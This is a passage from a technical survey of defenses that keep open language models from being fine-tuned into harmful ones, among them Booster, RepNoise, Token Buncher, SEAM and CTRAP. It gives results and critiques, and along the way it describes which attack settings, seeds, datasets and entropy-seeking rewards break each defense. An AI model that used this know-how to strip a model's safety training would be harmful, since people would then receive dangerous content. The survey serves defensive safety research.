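| 2,000 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

Booster's task accuracy was between 92.7 and 94.6 percent, as good as or better than that of ordinary alignment. With 1,000 examples, raising the harmful share to 20 percent increased Booster's harmful score to 25.5, compared with 61.7 for ordinary alignment. The defender needed surprisingly little harmful data. Training against 50 harmful examples gave a harmful score of 5.1, but training against 20 gave 54.0. Booster's alignment took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 for ordinary alignment.

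These figures, like those for Vaccine and Targeted Vaccine, are now mainly of historical interest. The attacks used LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, with a learning rate 50 to 100 times lower than the defender's learning rate for alignment. Even against these attacks, the table shows Booster's protection weakening as the runs got longer, and Vaccine's had almost disappeared by 2,500 examples.

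### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine changes how the model computes the safety gradient, and Booster adds a separate term, so a defender can use both in the same training step. Huang and colleagues combined them in 2024 with only 500 alignment examples. Averaged over the five dataset sizes, the harmful score fell from 45.1 with Booster alone to 41.2 with both.

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) studied the combination more fully in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*. Each step of their VaccineBooster computes the two harmful gradients, restores the original weights, and then makes Vaccine's two passes on the safety data, for about four passes instead of one. They aligned Llama-2-7B this way and then fine-tuned it for one epoch on 500 harmful examples.

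| Defense | Refusals before attack | Refusals after attack | Moderation score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 100% | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 100% | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 100% | 20% | 0.315 |

The moderation score comes from an automatic OpenAI service, and lower values mean safer text. Akram and colleagues see a trade-off in these results. Perturbing the activations seems to make the content less harmful, while Booster's penalty seems to preserve explicit refusals.

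The evidence for this trade-off is very thin, as the paper acknowledges. The test used ten prompts, so refusal rates of 50 and 20 percent mean five refusals and two. When VaccineBooster was trained a second time with the same settings, its refusal rate after the attack was 40 percent instead of 20. Varying λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 produced refusal rates of 30, 40, 30 and 30 percent, with no trend. The effect of ρ on content is somewhat clearer. Raising it from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, though not steadily.

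The study's default λ of 0.001 raises another doubt, because Huang and colleagues used 5 and already found weak protection at 0.1. At one five-thousandth of the original weight, Booster's penalty may have had almost no effect, which would make "Booster only" close to ordinary alignment. The study did not test an undefended model, which could have settled this. The activation shifts also differ from Vaccine's, because each layer gets the full allowance ρ instead of a share. With 32 layers, the same ρ produces a total perturbation more than five times as large. It also disturbs the last layers as much as the others, which Liu and colleagues had found harmful.

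The drop in refusals is much larger than these uncertainties. All three models refused every prompt before the attack and at most half of them afterwards. The study did not measure accuracy on a permitted task, so it provides no current estimate of how much accuracy an ordinary customer would lose because of the protection.

### One step against a long run

Booster's penalty limits how far the harmful loss can fall within a distance α of the released weights, but not beyond it. By a rough calculation, a simulated step of length α = 0.1 covers about two of the 2,000 steps in the standard attack. Adam moves each weight by at most about the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.00001, a step that changes 20 million added weights, a plausible number for these experiments, has a length of up to about 0.045.

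A less productive first step does not guarantee a longer attack. In the convex example, a fine-tuner who moves w by 0.1 per step needs 20 steps to reach the harmful optimum from w = 2, but only 10 from w = 1. Moving the model from 2 to 1 would therefore halve both the penalty and the number of steps the attack needs.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested these defenses against stronger attacks by fine-tuning all the weights of the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attacked model complied 56 percent of the time after ordinary alignment, 57 percent after Booster and 73 percent after Vaccine. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method and covers one small model, but it is consistent with the decline in Booster's own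 results. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports a similar pattern across a wider set of defenses. Harmfulness was higher at the end of fine-tuning than at release in all 72 defended runs.

The rival method, PATCHER, keeps Vaccine's aim but uses a realistic disturbance. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. The next 1,000 training steps minimize

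½f(θ + δ) + ½f(θ)

so that the model refuses both with and without that change. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 simulated steps, less than a tenth of TAR's total, because each simulated attack serves for many updates. Compliance on AdvBench after the attack fell to 18 percent, and accuracy on mathematics after fine-tuning was about the same as with ordinary alignment. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with 3.32 for Booster and 1.00 for ordinary alignment.

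The length of the simulated attack was decisive. With 50 steps the protection was poor, and it improved quickly up to 300. The paper offers a theoretical reason. If the defender simulates T_train steps and the real attack takes T_test, the relative error in the defender's gradient is at most about

η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)]

for a small enough learning rate η. M₋ and M₊ are limits on the curvature of the harmful and safety losses, and G limits the ratio of their gradients. A longer simulation shrinks the second term, but not by much. For a 2,000-step attack, going from 50 simulated steps to 300 reduces it by only 13 percent. The bound gives the right direction, but it can't account for the size of the improvement.

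PATCHER also kept the harmful loss higher during simulated attacks than ordinary alignment did, even though the defender had trained only on refusals. A large enough disturbance may therefore produce some of the second kind of flatness along with the first. However, the protection depended on the fine-tuner's data. When the harmful examples came from a different collection, Toxic-DPO, the attacked model complied with 71 percent of AdvBench requests, compared with 76 percent after ordinary alignment.

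## Noised representations and low-entropy outputs

Vaccine disturbs a model's activations during training so that its refusals survive similar disturbances later. Representation noising (RepNoise) also acts on the activations, but only on those for harmful text. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) train the model until these activations resemble random noise, so that they contain little that fine-tuning can use. Token Buncher, a later defense against reinforcement learning, acts on the outputs. It makes the model so certain of its answers to harmful requests that they hardly vary, and reinforcement learning needs varied answers to learn from.

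### The RepNoise loss

RepNoise needs harmful requests that each come with both a harmful answer and a safe one. The defender minimizes

ℓ_stability + βℓ_noise − α log ℓ_ascent

The stability term is the cross-entropy on the safe answers. The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from samples of Gaussian noise, averaged over all layers. The ascent term is the cross-entropy on the harmful answers, and its minus sign means training raises it. The defender computes the ascent term at every layer by feeding that layer's activations directly into the model's final output layer. The noise and ascent terms both leave out the words of the request, since the model still has to understand a request to refuse it.

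Rosati, Wehner and colleagues take the logarithm because the ascent term could otherwise dominate the loss. The gradient of log ℓ is ∇ℓ/ℓ, so the upward push weakens as the loss grows, a little like SOPHON's fading losses. The main experiments used α = 1 and β = 0.001. (These are the roles the two weights have in the published algorithm. The paper's equations swap them.)

### The argument from information

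The argument for adding noise is based on mutual information, I(X;Z), which measures how much information the activations Z contain about the text X. Later layers receive the text only through Z, so they can't recover anything that Z has lost. If Z had the same Gaussian distribution for every text, I(X;Z) would be zero and no later layer could predict the harmful answer. The paper also offers a proof that fine-tuning is least likely to reach a harmful model when it starts from the weights with the lowest I(X;Z).

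This argument has two gaps. First, the noise term compares a whole batch of activations with Gaussian noise, and a batch can look Gaussian even if each text maps to its own fixed point, in which case Z still identifies the text. Second, the proof relies on a simplified model of fine-tuning in which larger gradients make a path harder to follow. Gradient descent usually moves faster where gradients are large, so the theory does not predict that RepNoise leaves the fine-tuner with little gradient.

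### Results and the layers that matter

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues defended Llama-2-7B-chat with 10,000 paired examples from BeaverTails and then fine-tuned it on harmful answers from the same collection. A classifier scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The researchers repeated the defense with some layers frozen to find out which layers mattered.

| Defense | 1,000 examples, rate 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, rate 0.00003 | 1,000 examples, rate 0.00006 |
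|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise, all layers | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer frozen | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20–31 frozen | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10–20 frozen | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 frozen | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The defense evidently has to change the early layers, because raising the harmful loss at the output alone mostly changed the last layers and failed against all but the weakest attacks. Freezing only the last layer let the longer attack succeed, but freezing the last twelve layers did not. This doesn't fit the pattern, possibly because the defense varies a lot between training runs.

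In the main tests, the defender trained on the same examples as the fine-tuner. RepNoise also worked when the fine-tuner used unseen examples from BeaverTails, or one of five categories of harm that the defender had left out. The effect on ordinary users was modest. MMLU accuracy fell from 46 to 45 percent, and harmless fine-tuning on five writing tasks worked as well as before, but the model fully answered only 71 percent of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 88 percent.

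### Where RepNoise fails

At learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00002, the attack barely affected even the undefended model, so tests at those rates provide little evidence about the defense. RepNoise kept the score at 0.13 or below at the three rates in the main tests, from 0.00003 to 0.00008. At 0.0003, with 10,000 examples, the score rose to 0.74. A second pass through the data also broke the defense at 0.00008. At some of the rates where RepNoise appeared to work, the score was zero because the model no longer wrote fluent text.

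The defense is also sensitive to the random seed, the defender's learning rate and the choice of attack data. At a learning rate of 0.00008 with 10,000 examples, the score was about 0.11 with the standard seed but 0.75 and 0.77 with two others, although one of those two seeds is described elsewhere in the paper as resistant. Doubling the defender's own learning rate raised the score to 0.74. An attack with 100 examples from HEX-PHI, a different collection of harmful requests, also reached 0.74, while the same attack with BeaverTails examples reached only 0.06.

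Two other measurements weaken the information argument. The noise helps only in combination with the ascent term. Without that term, RepNoise gave no protection, and in the mildest attack the score was 0.77, well above the undefended model's 0.47. At the main setting, a linear probe distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones almost as well as before, with accuracy only 0.003 lower on average. The probe tests only whether the activations show that an answer is harmful, so other information may have been lost.

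### Zero information and one-step recovery

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved that even perfect noising would guarantee nothing about relearning speed. (Domenic Rosati is the lead author of both papers.) They consider a representation Z with zero mutual information with the target labels Y. This is a much stronger condition than a failed probe, because it means that no decoder can predict Y from Z better than it could from the label frequencies alone.

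Their counterexample has a single weight. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct label Y equals X, and the model computes Z = aX. The defender releases the model with a = 0, so Z is 0 for every input and reveals nothing about X or Y. Since X² = 1, the fine-tuner's squared loss is

½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²

The slope at a = 0 is −1. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, where the loss is zero.

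Recovery is this fast because gradient descent depends on how Z would change if the weight a changed. The derivative of Z with respect to a is X, the answer itself, even when a is zero. The same holds for any representation of the form Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is a fixed set of features from a pretrained network. Setting W to zero makes the output constant and removes all information about the label, but the output's derivatives with respect to W don't change because they depend only on φ(x).

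The gradient can also be zero when the representation carries no information. Suppose the model computes Z = abX, with two weights, a and b. At a = 0 and b = 1, one step again recovers the task. At a = 0 and b = 0, Z is equally uninformative, but both derivatives are zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. This second point is a saddle, so a small change to the weights can remove the obstruction. If the fine-tuner first sets both weights to 0.001, then at a learning rate of 0.1 the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.02 in roughly 80 steps.

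Rosati, Carbo and colleagues built a similar contrast on top of a frozen Pythia-160M, a small language model. They attached a classifier for news topics and set one of its matrices to zero, so that its outputs were identical for every article. Shrinking the features that feed into this matrix left the outputs unchanged but shrank the gradient. With full-size features, the classifier typically reached 70 percent accuracy after one step. With features at 2 percent of full size it took about 300 steps, and at 1.5 percent it did not reach that accuracy within 500. A fine-tuner can cancel this delay exactly by raising the learning rate, as long as the features are not zero.

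A test on BERT-Tiny resembled RepNoise more closely. The researchers trained the model so that its hidden states on two news topics matched randomly chosen states from other topics. A simple decoder then extracted less information about the two topics from the model's final layer than from a randomly initialized network's (0.115 compared with 0.140 nats, a unit of information). But the trained model relearned the topics in about 250 steps, while the random network needed more than 1,000 to learn them. In one run, a rescaling that left every output unchanged cut the relearning time from 280 steps to 25.

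RepNoise may slow an attack, but a defender who has removed the information still has to show separately that the gradients are unhelpful.

### Why reinforcement learning needs varied answers

RepNoise assumes that the fine-tuner has harmful answers to train on. Reinforcement learning needs only harmful requests and a reward model. The model writes its own answers, the reward model scores how harmful they are, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Buncher*, found that reinforcement learning made models more harmful than supervised fine-tuning did on a similar computing budget, and did less damage to their other abilities. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 8 to 45 percent in 50 minutes on two graphics processors, while accuracy on school mathematics stayed at 89 percent.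 Supervised fine-tuning at a common learning rate gave 38 percent unsafe answers and cut mathematics accuracy to 33 percent. RepNoise offered little protection against reinforcement learning. Across three models and four algorithms, the defended models gave unsafe answers to 41 to 65 percent of HarmBench requests, compared with 43 to 57 percent for undefended ones.

The main attack used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples K answers to each request and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i is

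Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄)/σ

where R̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Suppose that one of four answers is harmful and earns 0.9, while three refusals earn 0.1 each. The advantages are 1.73 for the harmful answer and −0.58 for each refusal. If all four answers are the same refusal, every reward equals the average and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. In practice, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, software sets the advantage to zero, and the reward then contributes nothing to the gradient.

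This happens only if the answers are identical, or at least receive identical rewards. Because GRPO divides by σ, rewards of 0.12, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 produce the same advantages as the example above. A fine-tuner can also skip the requests that give no signal. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models, discards questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. That would help an attacker only if some harmful requests still produced varied answers.

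Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this weakness, because the correct token comes from the fine-tuner's data and the model never has to produce it. To compare the two, we can treat a whole answer as a single choice between a harmful answer, which has probability p and reward 1, and a refusal, which has reward 0. The gradient columns show the average gradient on the harmful answer's logit.

| p | Entropy | Chance that four samples differ | Reinforcement gradient, p(1 − p) | Supervised gradient, 1 − p |
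|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 88% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 34% | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 4% | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.04% | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

As the model becomes more certain of its refusal, the reinforcement gradient vanishes and the supervised gradient approaches its maximum. This is why TAR, which defends against supervised fine-tuning, can maximize entropy while Token Buncher minimizes it.

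Feng and colleagues prove a general version, in which the length of the policy gradient is at most C√H. Here H is the average entropy of the model's answers, and C is a constant that depends on the largest possible reward and on how strongly the weights affect the logits. For one sampled answer, the gradient at the logits is A(e − π), where π lists the probabilities of all possible answers and e has a 1 for the sampled answer and 0 elsewhere. The average squared length of e − π is 1 − Σπᵢ², which never exceeds H. The proof assumes the model is still close to its starting point, so it covers only the early part of an attack.

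*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) showed that the gradient for a request vanishes whenever the rewards of the model's answers barely vary, even if the answers themselves do. Low entropy is a special case of this condition. Razin and colleagues thought near-certain outputs were unlikely in language models, but Token Buncher creates them on purpose. They also found that a little supervised fine-tuning beforehand helps. On some datasets, supervised training on 1 percent of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96 percent of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

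### Token Buncher

Feng and colleagues first minimized entropy directly on a set of harmful requests. This reduced unsafe answers after an attack only from 45 to 40.5 percent on Qwen2.5-7B, because some requests outside the training set still produced varied answers. Token Buncher therefore uses reinforcement learning for the defense too. The model samples answers to 10,000 harmful requests and receives a higher reward when their entropy is lower. On 800 harmless requests, the reward penalizes any change from the original model's predictions.

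The entropy reward favors confident answers whether or not they are refusals, so the defense depends on the model already refusing most of the time. One reasoning model gave unsafe answers on HarmBench 25 percent of the time before the defense, 12.5 percent after it, and 11.5 percent after the attack. This suggests that the defense made some harmful answers hard to change, along with the refusals.

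The other component, Token Noiser, defends against attacks that get past the low entropy. At each position in the answer, it trains the model to give 99 percent of the probability to the intended token and to spread the remaining 1 percent at random over the rest of the vocabulary. The random shares change at every step, so on average the model learns a flat distribution over the other tokens. A fine-tuner who pushes probability away from the refusal then raises the probability of thousands of irrelevant tokens along with the harmful ones, and the output turns to gibberish. Spreading probability also raises entropy, so training alternates between spreading it and lowering entropy.

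The three main models gave unsafe answers to at most 1.25 percent of HarmBench requests after attacks with four reinforcement learning algorithms. Before any attack, the defense lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score in school mathematics by less than two points. Ordinary fine-tuning on a number puzzle and on mathematics worked about as well on the defended model as on the undefended one.

An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B shows how much each component contributes. WMDP-evil is a version of WMDP in which the person asking states a malicious purpose. The "entropy-seeking" attack adds the entropy of the answers to the fine-tuner's reward. All values are percentages measured after the attack.

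| Defense and attack | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | WMDP-evil | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy only, standard attack | 1.25 | 46.7 | 89.0 |
| With Token Noiser, standard attack | 0.75 | 8.0 | 68.8 |
| Low entropy only, entropy-seeking attack | 44.75 | 39.2 | 87.8 |
| With Token Noiser, entropy-seeking attack | 0.20 | 6.6 | 58.4 |

Low entropy on its own stopped the standard attack from producing unsafe answers, but the attack still raised the WMDP-evil score, so the gradient can't have vanished completely. Low entropy failed altogether once the fine-tuner rewarded varied answers. Against that attack, the protection came from Token Noiser, which works by damaging the model, and the mathematics score fell by about 30 points.

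Higher sampling temperatures, larger groups of answers and attacks of up to 500 steps did not break the full defense, though the researchers do not appear to have varied the learning rate. Requests that used role-play and invented scenarios raised the share of unsafe answers to 13.5 percent, but it fell after the defender added some of these requests to the training data. Feng and colleagues also tried the remedy that Razin and colleagues had identified, with up to 2,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers before the reinforcement learning. This could restore some of the model's harmfulness, but it damaged the model's basic abilities. Adding a defense designed to make supervised fine-tuning self-destructive increased the damage.

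## Tying harmful learning to the collapse of other abilities

When TAR kept a model from relearning hazardous knowledge, the attack usually lowered the model's general accuracy too. Tamirisa and colleagues accepted this as a side effect, but SEAM and CTRAP, two methods from 2025, are designed mainly to cause such damage. The fine-tuner can still lower the loss, but the steps that do so are meant to ruin the model's other abilities, so that the fine-tuner ends up with a model that either still refuses or can't write a coherent sentence.

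### Opposed gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, built SEAM around two gradients. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary, benign instructions and answers. A small step down the harmful loss raises the benign loss if the two gradients point in opposing directions, so SEAM trains the model to minimize the cosine of the angle between them:

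c = g_h·g_b / (‖g_h‖‖g_b‖)

For example, a model with two weights might have a harmful-loss gradient g_h of (1, 0) and a benign-loss gradient g_b of (−0.9, 0.436). Both gradients have length 1, and their cosine is −0.9. One gradient descent step on the harmful loss, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves the weights by (−0.1, 0). The harmful loss falls by 0.1 and the benign loss rises by 0.09, so the benign loss rises 0.9 times as much as the harmful loss falls.

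In general, the benign loss rises by −c‖g_b‖/‖g_h‖ per unit reduction in the harmful loss. The cosine c ignores the gradients' lengths, so a defender could reach a cosine of −0.9 and still do little damage. If g_b were a tenth as long as g_h, the benign loss would rise by only 0.09 per unit. A well-trained model probably has a short benign gradient at release, so most of the damage would have to come later, as the weights move away from their released values.

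The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent. If g_h were (1, 0.01), the cosine would hardly change, but Adam's first step would move both weights about equally and the benign loss would rise by only 0.46 per unit.

### The rest of the SEAM loss

The full objective is

L_unlearn + αL_refuse + βc

with α = 1 and β = 0.01. The unlearning term raises the loss on harmful answers, using a logarithm and a layer-by-layer calculation much like RepNoise's ascent term. Its purpose is to give the fine-tuner farther to go, so that the attack takes more steps and does more damage. The refusal term is the cross-entropy on refusals that GPT-4o wrote for the same harmful requests.

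This objective doesn't train the model on ordinary text. It uses benign examples only to compute the cosine. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal term preserved general ability better than ordinary training on benign data, and that without the refusal term the model did little better than guessing.

The opposed gradients seem to cause the collapse. When the researchers removed the cosine term, attacks left general accuracy almost unchanged. Reducing β to 0.0001 had a similar effect. After an attack at a learning rate of 0.0001, the resulting model had a harmfulness score of 67.5 out of 100 and a general accuracy of 47.3 percent, compared with a score of 0.2 and an accuracy of 25.8 percent at the usual β.

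### Second derivatives without a Hessian

SOPHON and TAR save computing by leaving out second derivatives. SEAM can't, because the cosine depends on the weights only through the two gradients, and second derivatives describe how gradients change. Write u_h and u_b for the gradients scaled to length 1, and H_h and H_b for the Hessians of the two losses. The gradient of the cosine is

H_h(u_b − cu_h)/‖g_h‖ + H_b(u_h − cu_b)/‖g_b‖

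The vector u_b − cu_h is the part of the benign direction perpendicular to the harmful gradient, and u_h − cu_b is the part of the harmful direction perpendicular to the benign gradient. Only these perpendicular parts affect the angle between the two gradients, since lengthening a gradient doesn't change its direction.

For a model with seven billion weights, each Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. But the formula needs only the product of a Hessian and a vector v, and the defender can estimate that from two gradients:

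Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

The defender moves the weights slightly along v, computes the gradient again, and divides the change by ε. The cosine term therefore takes four gradient calculations per update, two at the current weights and two at the shifted ones. Wang and colleagues prove that the error is at most about

(ε/2)(M_h/‖g_h‖ + M_b/‖g_b‖)

where M_h and M_b limit how fast each Hessian changes nearby. A smaller ε reduces this error but makes rounding worse, because the defender is subtracting two nearly equal gradients. In tests, 0.000001 was too small and 0.01 too large, and the researchers settled on 0.001. Including the cosine term made training take about three times as long.

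### SEAM under attack

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat. The defender trained for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 benign ones. The attack then updated all the weights for 250 steps on 1,000 other harmful examples. General accuracy is the average over four mostly multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 25 percent. The figures are averages over 20 random seeds.

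| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | General accuracy, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General accuracy, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the lower learning rates, SEAM mainly obstructs the attack. In sample answers after the attack at 0.00005, the model still refused in fluent English, although it had lost about eight points of general accuracy. The model collapsed somewhere between 0.00008 and 0.0001. Once collapsed, it answered with long strings of "to", "the", "and" and commas, which explains the harmfulness scores near zero.

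Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 and its general accuracy exceeds 30 percent. No attack in their main comparison met this definition, but two attacks on other models did. The protected Llama-3.1-8B had a harmfulness of 12.6 and an accuracy of 35.5 percent after an attack at a learning rate of 0.00005. For Llama-3.2-3B at 0.0001, the figures were 17.5 and 40.4 percent. Both results are poor for an attacker, since the undefended versions reached a harmfulness of about 78 with much higher accuracy, but they show that an attack can sometimes make a protected model harmful without fully collapsing its other abilities.

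Permitted fine-tuning worked about as well on the SEAM model as on the undefended one. Accuracy was 94.4 percent on film reviews (94.0 without SEAM), 89.7 percent on news topics (90.0) and 17.3 percent on school mathematics (18.8). The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, a harder test of whether permitted training accidentally triggers the collapse. General accuracy stayed at 52.4 percent, and the model wrongly refused fewer safe requests than before. However, this test used LoRA, and even harmful fine-tuning with LoRA had done only modest damage to the SEAM model, leaving it with 44 to 49 percent accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when all the weights are trained on such prompts.

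### CTRAP's collapse trap

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) specify that the ruined model should answer everything with one fixed token e, such as "error". The collapse loss is the average of −log p(e) over every position in a set of ordinary conversations, where p(e) is the probability the model gives to e. A model that always produces e has a collapse loss near zero.

The defender wants a low collapse loss after a harmful step, but not before it. With f for the loss on refusals and helpful answers, and C for the collapse loss, the objective is

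f(θ) + λC(θ − αg_h)

where α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1. Each update goes like this:

1. The defender computes the harmful gradient g_h on a batch of harmful answers.
2. One step of length α‖g_h‖ along −g_h gives the simulated fine-tuned weights.
3. The defender computes the gradient of the collapse loss at those weights, using ordinary conversations.
4. The original weights receive an update that combines this gradient with the gradient of f.

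Yi and colleagues report three gradient calculations per update, which suggests they use the first-order approximation. Alignment took 2.8 times as long as usual.

CTRAP rewards a harmful gradient g_h that points the same way as the gradient of the collapse loss, g_c, because for a small step C(θ − αg_h) is roughly C(θ) − αg_h·g_c. A step that lowers the harmful loss then also lowers the collapse loss. SEAM, by contrast, only requires the harmful direction to be uphill for the benign loss. It simulates no step and specifies no form of failure. Because CTRAP evaluates the model after a simulated step, it is also sensitive to the step size α. With 100 harmful examples on Llama-2-7B, the harmful score after the attack was 2.2 at α = 0.1, but 12.2 at 0.01 and 10.5 at 1. Without the trap it was 13.0.

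Harmful answers are fluent text, so a model that has started to repeat the word "error" will have a high loss on them, and the fine-tuner's next gradient step directly counteracts the collapse. The trap works only if the damage is hard to repair by training on fluent text, and the objective doesn't optimize for that.

### CTRAP under attack

The experiments trained LoRA weights at a learning rate of 0.00001 for 20 passes through the data, which took 200 to 1,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of request-and-answer pairs that a classifier judged harmful, by number of harmful examples in the attack.

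| Model | Defense | 100 examples | 300 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Ordinary alignment | 7.1 | 43.8 | 65.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CTRAP | 2.7 | 2.5 | 11.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary alignment | 13.0 | 36.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | CTRAP | 2.2 | 2.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | Ordinary alignment | 6.1 | 21.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | CTRAP | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The protection on Llama-2-7B was already failing at 500 examples, while the protection on Qwen2-7B showed no sign of weakening. Li and colleagues, who compared fine-tuning defenses under the same conditions, also found that a defense's effect depends on the model's architecture and prior alignment. The learning rate was a fiftieth of the defender's, and Yi and colleagues did not vary it. Averaged over the three models, the trap barely affected permitted fine-tuning. Accuracy was 93.7 percent on film reviews (93.0 without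 the trap), 84.9 percent on news topics (85.6) and 40.7 percent on school mathematics (unchanged).

The paper doesn't report general accuracy after an attack, a strange omission for a method meant to cause collapse. Its evidence is a set of sample answers and a plot. Some answers begin to address the harmful request and then repeat "error" to the end. The plot shows the collapse loss rising during harmful fine-tuning, but by the paper's formula this loss should fall as the model produces more of the fixed token. The plot may actually show the ordinary loss on conversations, in which case the rise does indicate damage.

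An outside test found much less damage. *A Few Steps Further*, a 2026 comparison of six defenses, applied CTRAP to Zephyr-7B and fine-tuned the model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the harmfulness score rose from 0.028 to 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1, and general accuracy fell from 57.4 to 50.1 percent. The score measures how useful an answer is for the harmful request, so repeated "error" tokens would not have raised it. The defense itself had already lowered accuracy from 66.4 to 57.4 percent, a larger drop than the one caused by the attack that was supposed to trigger the collapse.

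*A Few Steps Further* also tested SDD, which trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this habit will damage the model's ability to follow instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B at the same learning rate, the models defended with SDD and CTRAP ended almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one. Each result comes from a single run. *A Few Steps Further* did not tune CTRAP's settings for each model or test SEAM.

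### Mixing in benign data

An attacker who wants a useful model has an obvious reason to include benign examples, and on a fine-tuning service they also help to hide the harmful ones. In the two-weight example, suppose that a share p of the data is harmful. The combined gradient is pg_h + (1 − p)g_b, and one step changes the losses by

harmful: −η[p − 0.9(1 − p)]

benign: −η[(1 − p) − 0.9p]

At p = 0.2, the benign loss falls by 0.62η and the harmful loss rises by 0.52η. The benign examples dominate, and because the gradients are opposed, training on them reverses what the model learns from the harmful examples. SEAM should therefore resist such an attack without collapsing.

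When 20 percent of the data was harmful, the undefended Llama-2-7B reached a harmfulness of 76.6, while the SEAM model reached 9.5 and kept a general accuracy of 50.8 percent. The SEAM model's accuracy stayed between 50.7 and 52.6 percent at every harmful share tested, although Wang and colleagues describe a gradual loss of ability as that share grows. The opposed gradients protected the model here by slowing harmful learning.

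They also tried adding a benign loss to harmful fine-tuning, with up to 0.2 times the weight of the harmful loss. At the highest weight, harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4 and general accuracy from 42.7 to 44.6 percent. The example suggests why both changes are small. In it, a weight of 0.2 offsets less than a quarter of the rise in benign loss. Holding the benign loss steady would take a weight of 0.9, and the harmful loss would still fall at 19 percent of its original rate.

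A mixture with 20 percent harmful data corresponds roughly to a benign weight of 4, so neither set of tests covers weights between 0.2 and 4. In the example, both losses fall when the weight is between 0.9 and 1.11, a nearly even mixture. Such a range exists unless the gradients are exactly opposed. Real gradients differ in length and change during training, so we can't tell from the example where the range would lie for Llama-2-7B, or whether it would last long enough to matter. The paper leaves attacks that try to preserve the model's abilities mainly to future work.

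Yi and colleagues also tested attacks that mixed film reviews with up to 25 percent harmful examples. CTRAP kept the harmful score at or below 5.0 on all three models, compared with 21.8 to 30.2 for ordinary alignment. But if the attacks used the default dataset of 500 examples, they contained at most 125 harmful ones, about as many as the weakest purely harmful attack. Booster did slightly better than CTRAP on Llama-2-7B in this test. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the reviews after these attacks, so it is unclear whether the customer would have received a working model.

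### Beyond the released weights

SEAM's objective controls the angle between the gradients at the weights the defender releases. It contains no simulated attack, so it doesn't directly control the angle 200 steps later. If the losses were simple bowls, the gradients would become more opposed. For example, if both losses in the two-weight example have a curvature of 1 in every direction, a step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the cosine from −0.9 to about −0.95, because moving away from the benign optimum steepens the slope back toward it. In a real network, the gradients could become either more or less opposed, depending on the shape of the loss surface.

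Wang and colleagues' main evidence about gradients is a set of plots made with principal component analysis, which projects high-dimensional data onto a few directions. In these plots, the harmful and benign gradients of the released SEAM model lie more than 90 degrees apart. However, the standard version of this analysis first subtracts the average of all the data, which puts the centers of two equal-sized groups on opposite sides of zero whatever the original angle between them. The plots are therefore weak evidence about whether the gradients are opposed. The training curves are better evidence because they show the cosine falling sharply and then holding steady, but Wang and colleagues did not measure the cosine during an attack.

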